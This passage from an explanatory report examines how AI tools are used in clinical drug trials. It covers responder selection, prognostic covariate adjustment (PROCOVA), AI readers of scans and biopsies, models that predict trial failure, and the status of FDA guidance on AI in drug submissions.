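It may be too early for the screening tools to have affected these timelines. A Phase III trial that ended in 2025 probably chose its hospitals in 2022 or 2023, before the Boston results came out. The gaps between trials also grew, and faster patient screening doesn't shorten the months a company spends deciding whether to go ahead, raising money or agreeing the next trial with regulators. The longer timelines show that AI hasn't yet sped up the industry as a whole, but the screening tools may still work where hospitals use them.

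Drug companies have a strong incentive to keep trying. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites industry estimates that each day of delayed enrolment costs between $600,000 and $8 million in lost revenue.

### Choosing patients who are likely to respond

A drug may work well in some patients and not at all in others. Including the others dilutes the average benefit, and the number of patients a trial needs rises with the square of the dilution:

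Patients needed ∝ 1 ÷ (average benefit)²

Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients with a disease, and a model identifies a group in which 80% would benefit. Testing the drug only in that group doubles the average benefit and cuts the number of patients needed by three quarters. The company could instead keep the trial the same size, in which case a trial with a 29% chance of detecting the benefit in the ordinary mix of patients would have an 80% chance in the selected group. Good selection can therefore turn a probable failure into a probable success without changing the molecule, although doctors might then be able to prescribe the drug only to the kind of patient in the trial.

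Wong and colleagues found that trials succeed more often when they select patients by biomarker. These trials mostly rely on known biology, such as a tumour mutation. AI might make similar selection possible for diseases with no single marker. *Artificial intelligence in oncology drug development and management* describes models that combine many kinds of data to sort patients into subgroups and predict how each will do.

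To learn who responds to a new drug, a model must train on results from many people who took it and many who didn't, and those results barely exist before Phase II. It is much easier to predict who will get worse without treatment, because researchers have records of thousands of such patients.

Tam, Laurent and colleagues (2025) took this easier route in *AI‐driven patient selection can drastically reduce sample sizes in Alzheimer's disease*. They used data from more than 5,300 patients to simulate 18-month trials, first with the entry criteria of recent real trials and then leaving out people their model expected to stay stable. A drug that slows decline can't show a benefit in someone who wasn't going to decline. If half the patients in a 400-person trial would have stayed stable, a trial of about 100 decliners chosen by a perfect model could have the same power, and the company would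 have to screen only about 200 people to find them.

Real models make mistakes, so the saving would be smaller. The researchers all work for Perceiv AI, the company behind the model, and they tested it in simulations, not in a new trial. The model predicts decline, not response to a drug. It could help a trial show that an effective Alzheimer's drug works, but it can't identify the 40% of patients for whom a drug works.

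### Predicting how each patient would do without the drug

Patients in a trial vary widely, and this variation can hide a drug's effect. Some of it is predictable. For example, an older patient with poor memory scores will probably decline faster than a younger one with good scores, whichever treatment they get. Accounting for these expected differences in the analysis leaves less unexplained variation, which makes the drug's effect easier to see.

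The method, called prognostic covariate adjustment or PROCOVA, has four steps.

1. Researchers train a model on untreated patients from earlier studies, and then lock it so that nobody can change it.
2. When the new trial starts, the model takes each patient's initial data and predicts how that patient would do without the drug. People often call the prediction a digital twin.
3. The trial runs as usual, with a real control group.
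4. The statisticians include the prediction in the final analysis, in the same way as they might include age.

If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes within each group,

Variance after adjustment ≈ (1 − r²) × variance before adjustment

The number of patients needed falls in the same proportion. With r = 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, so a trial could enroll about 25% fewer patients with the same power, or keep all its patients and gain power. The table uses a trial that would need 400 patients for 80% power without adjustment.

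| Correlation (r) | Variance removed | Patients needed for 80% power | Power with all 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 336 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 | 98% |

In practice the correlation has been towards the low end. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AWARE, a finished Phase II trial of AbbVie's Alzheimer's drug tilavonemab. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports that the trial had 453 participants and that the researchers trained their model on data from 6,736 people in earlier trials and observational studies. Adjustment removed 9–15% of the variance in the results at week 96, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.39. In the invented example at the start of this section, that would raise the Phase II success rate from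 about 30% to between 31% and 32%.

Adjusting for patients' initial characteristics without AI may do nearly as well. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) reanalysed 50 real trials and found that this adjustment removed a median of 13.3% of the variance for outcomes measured on a scale, and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine-learning methods were nearly as precise as simpler ones in large trials but generally less precise in small ones. Those methods were trained on the trial itself, whereas PROCOVA is trained on earlier patients, so a small trial should affect it less. Still, an AI prediction should be judged by how much variance it removes beyond a few well-chosen measurements that any statistician could include at no extra cost.

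Adjustment doesn't make an ineffective drug more likely to succeed in a trial. Because patients are assigned to the drug at random, the predictions are about the same on average in both groups, so adjusting for them makes the estimated benefit more precise without pushing it up or down. If the true benefit is zero, the estimate tends to fall closer to zero, and the risk of a false positive doesn't change. Tilavonemab did not slow Alzheimer's, and greater precision could only have made that clearer.

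By the same logic, Yang (2026) explains in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, a model's poor prediction misses an opportunity but leaves the trial's comparison valid, provided the researchers finalize the prediction in advance and use only data from before treatment.

A company takes a bigger risk if it shrinks the trial in advance. Suppose it expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols 300 patients instead of 400, but the correlation turns out to be 0.3. The trial's power, or its chance of detecting a drug that works, is then 72% instead of 80%. Smith and colleagues, some of whom work for Unlearn.AI, which develops such models, suggest checking the model's performance partway through, without revealing who got the drug, and enrolling more patients if necessary. A smaller trial also produces less safety data, which predictions of how patients would do without the drug can't replace.

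Salehizadeh regards statistics as one of the areas where gains are easy. Yet a better analysis raises a trial's statistical power directly, while faster enrolment raises it only if the trial would otherwise have enrolled too few patients.

Some companies want to go further and replace the control group with predictions. A bad model can then make a useless drug look good. If the model predicts that untreated patients will lose five points on a memory test, but better care means they now lose four, a drug with no effect will appear to prevent one point of decline. Yang points out that without a real control group, the trial's own data can't reveal the error. This use of AI could raise the success rate by letting more ineffective drugs pass.

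### Reading scans and tissue samples

In many trials, the result depends on someone's judgement of an image. Two radiologists may score the same X-ray differently, which adds noise to the results. If reading errors caused 20% of the variance in a trial's results and software removed half of that variance, the trial would need 10% fewer patients.

Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, tested AI readers on spinal X-rays from two finished Phase III trials run by Novartis, their employer. They compared the standard method, which uses two human readers and sends disagreements to arbitration, with two alternatives.

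- **AI as a supporting reader.** If the AI agrees with the first human, the human's score stands. If not, a second human reads the X-ray. The AI's score never enters the result.
- **AI as an independent reader.** The AI replaces the second human, and its score counts.

Using the AI as a supporting reader cut the share of patients who needed a second human reader from 100% to 60%, and the share who needed arbitration from 49% to 39%. If every reading takes the same effort, that is about 20% less work. The trial's conclusions didn't change, although the model was only moderately accurate. When the researchers replaced the model with one that gave random scores, the supporting-reader method saved no work but still gave sound results, while the independent-reader method almost doubled the average disease score.

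The independent reader also did badly in the second trial, whose patients had much milder disease than those the model was trained on. The changes it measured in the spinal score varied about three times as much between patients as those measured by human readers, which would make a real benefit far harder to detect.

An AI whose score never counts is safe, but it can't make the final scores more consistent, so it mainly saves money. To raise a trial's power, the AI's readings would have to count and be more consistent than people's, and in this study they weren't more consistent. Neither trial had found a significant effect on spinal damage, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI would help to detect one.

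According to IntuitionLabs, regulators have qualified AIM-NASH, an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies, for use in drug trials, but pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation.

### Predicting which trials will fail

Companies already estimate each drug's chance of success before paying for the next trial, usually from industry averages and the opinions of their own experts. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025), a doctoral project supported by the drugmaker Biogen, aimed to improve these estimates for diseases of the brain and nervous system. Doane trained a language model on descriptions of pre-2019 trials in the US public registry and on labels other researchers had worked out for whether each trial succeeded, then tested how well it predicted the results of trials from 2019 to mid-2024.

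Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the model would rank the successful one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its estimates were closer to the truth than industry benchmarks were 70% of the time, and their squared error was 40% lower.

The benchmarks were weak, though. The model's average squared error was 0.185, which implies about 0.31 for the benchmarks. Giving every trial a 50% chance of success would produce an error of 0.25, and the model's error is 26% lower than that.

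The model also lacks the most useful evidence, which is how safe and effective the drug was in its earlier trials. A company's own experts have access to those results. A model that scores well on old trials may also do worse on new ones. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* warns of data leakage, in which a model learns from information that would not have been available at the time, and of dataset shift, in which new cases differ from the old ones. A registry entry that a sponsor edited after the trial began could cause leakage, and a new type of drug could cause dataset shift.

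Even a model this imperfect could greatly change a company's success rate. Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for Phase II, of which 30 would succeed. It scores them with a model that ranks pairs correctly 74% of the time, then drops the lowest-scoring half.

| | Trials run | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| With the model | 50 | 22 | 44% |

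(The split assumes that the scores of good and bad drugs follow bell curves of equal width.) The success rate rises by 14 percentage points, but no drug has improved, and patients lose eight that would have worked. A company that reported only the 44% success rate could seem to have found much better drugs.

However, the company has saved the cost of 50 trials. If it has another 100 candidates of the same quality and screens them the same way, it can run 100 trials in total and get 44 successes instead of 30. Prediction is therefore most valuable to companies with more candidates than they can afford to test, which may soon include much of the industry if Booth is right about the coming glut. It is least valuable to a small biotech with a single drug, which has no other candidate to spend the savings on.

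### Where FDA guidance stands

The FDA's main guidance on AI in drug submissions is still a draft. The guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Drug Discovery News lists it as "still pending finalization", and Yang still described it as a draft in November 2026.

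The draft sets out seven steps. A company defines the question the model will help answer, specifies the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Smith and colleagues rate the consequences of an error as low when a company uses PROCOVA to shrink a trial, since the main danger is missing an effect. Yang rates both reliance and potential harm as near the highest when a model replaces the control group in a trial meant to support approval.

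Companies can use the safer methods without waiting for the final version. The FDA's 2023 guidance on adjusting for patients' initial characteristics is final, and it leaves room for locked prognostic scores if the company specifies them before seeing the results, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on PROCOVA in 2022 for Phase II and III trials with outcomes measured on a continuous scale. The FDA handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten broad principles for good AI practice, though these don't endorse any particular use.

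It is unclear when the draft will become final. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri of the trial-services company Parexel, one of Smith's co-authors, said it was unclear who now led the work across the agency. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that in the same month the FDA's drug centre added to its plans for the year a guideline on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies, though it isn't obliged to follow those plans. By mid-November the agency had renamed its AI pages under an executive order, and it now calls the technology "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

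The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme to see how AI could improve early-phase trials. Companies and academics have asked it to set specific goals and metrics first, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. If the agency measured enrolment times and trial results against comparable trials without AI, the pilot could add to the scarce evidence from bodies that neither build nor sell the tools.
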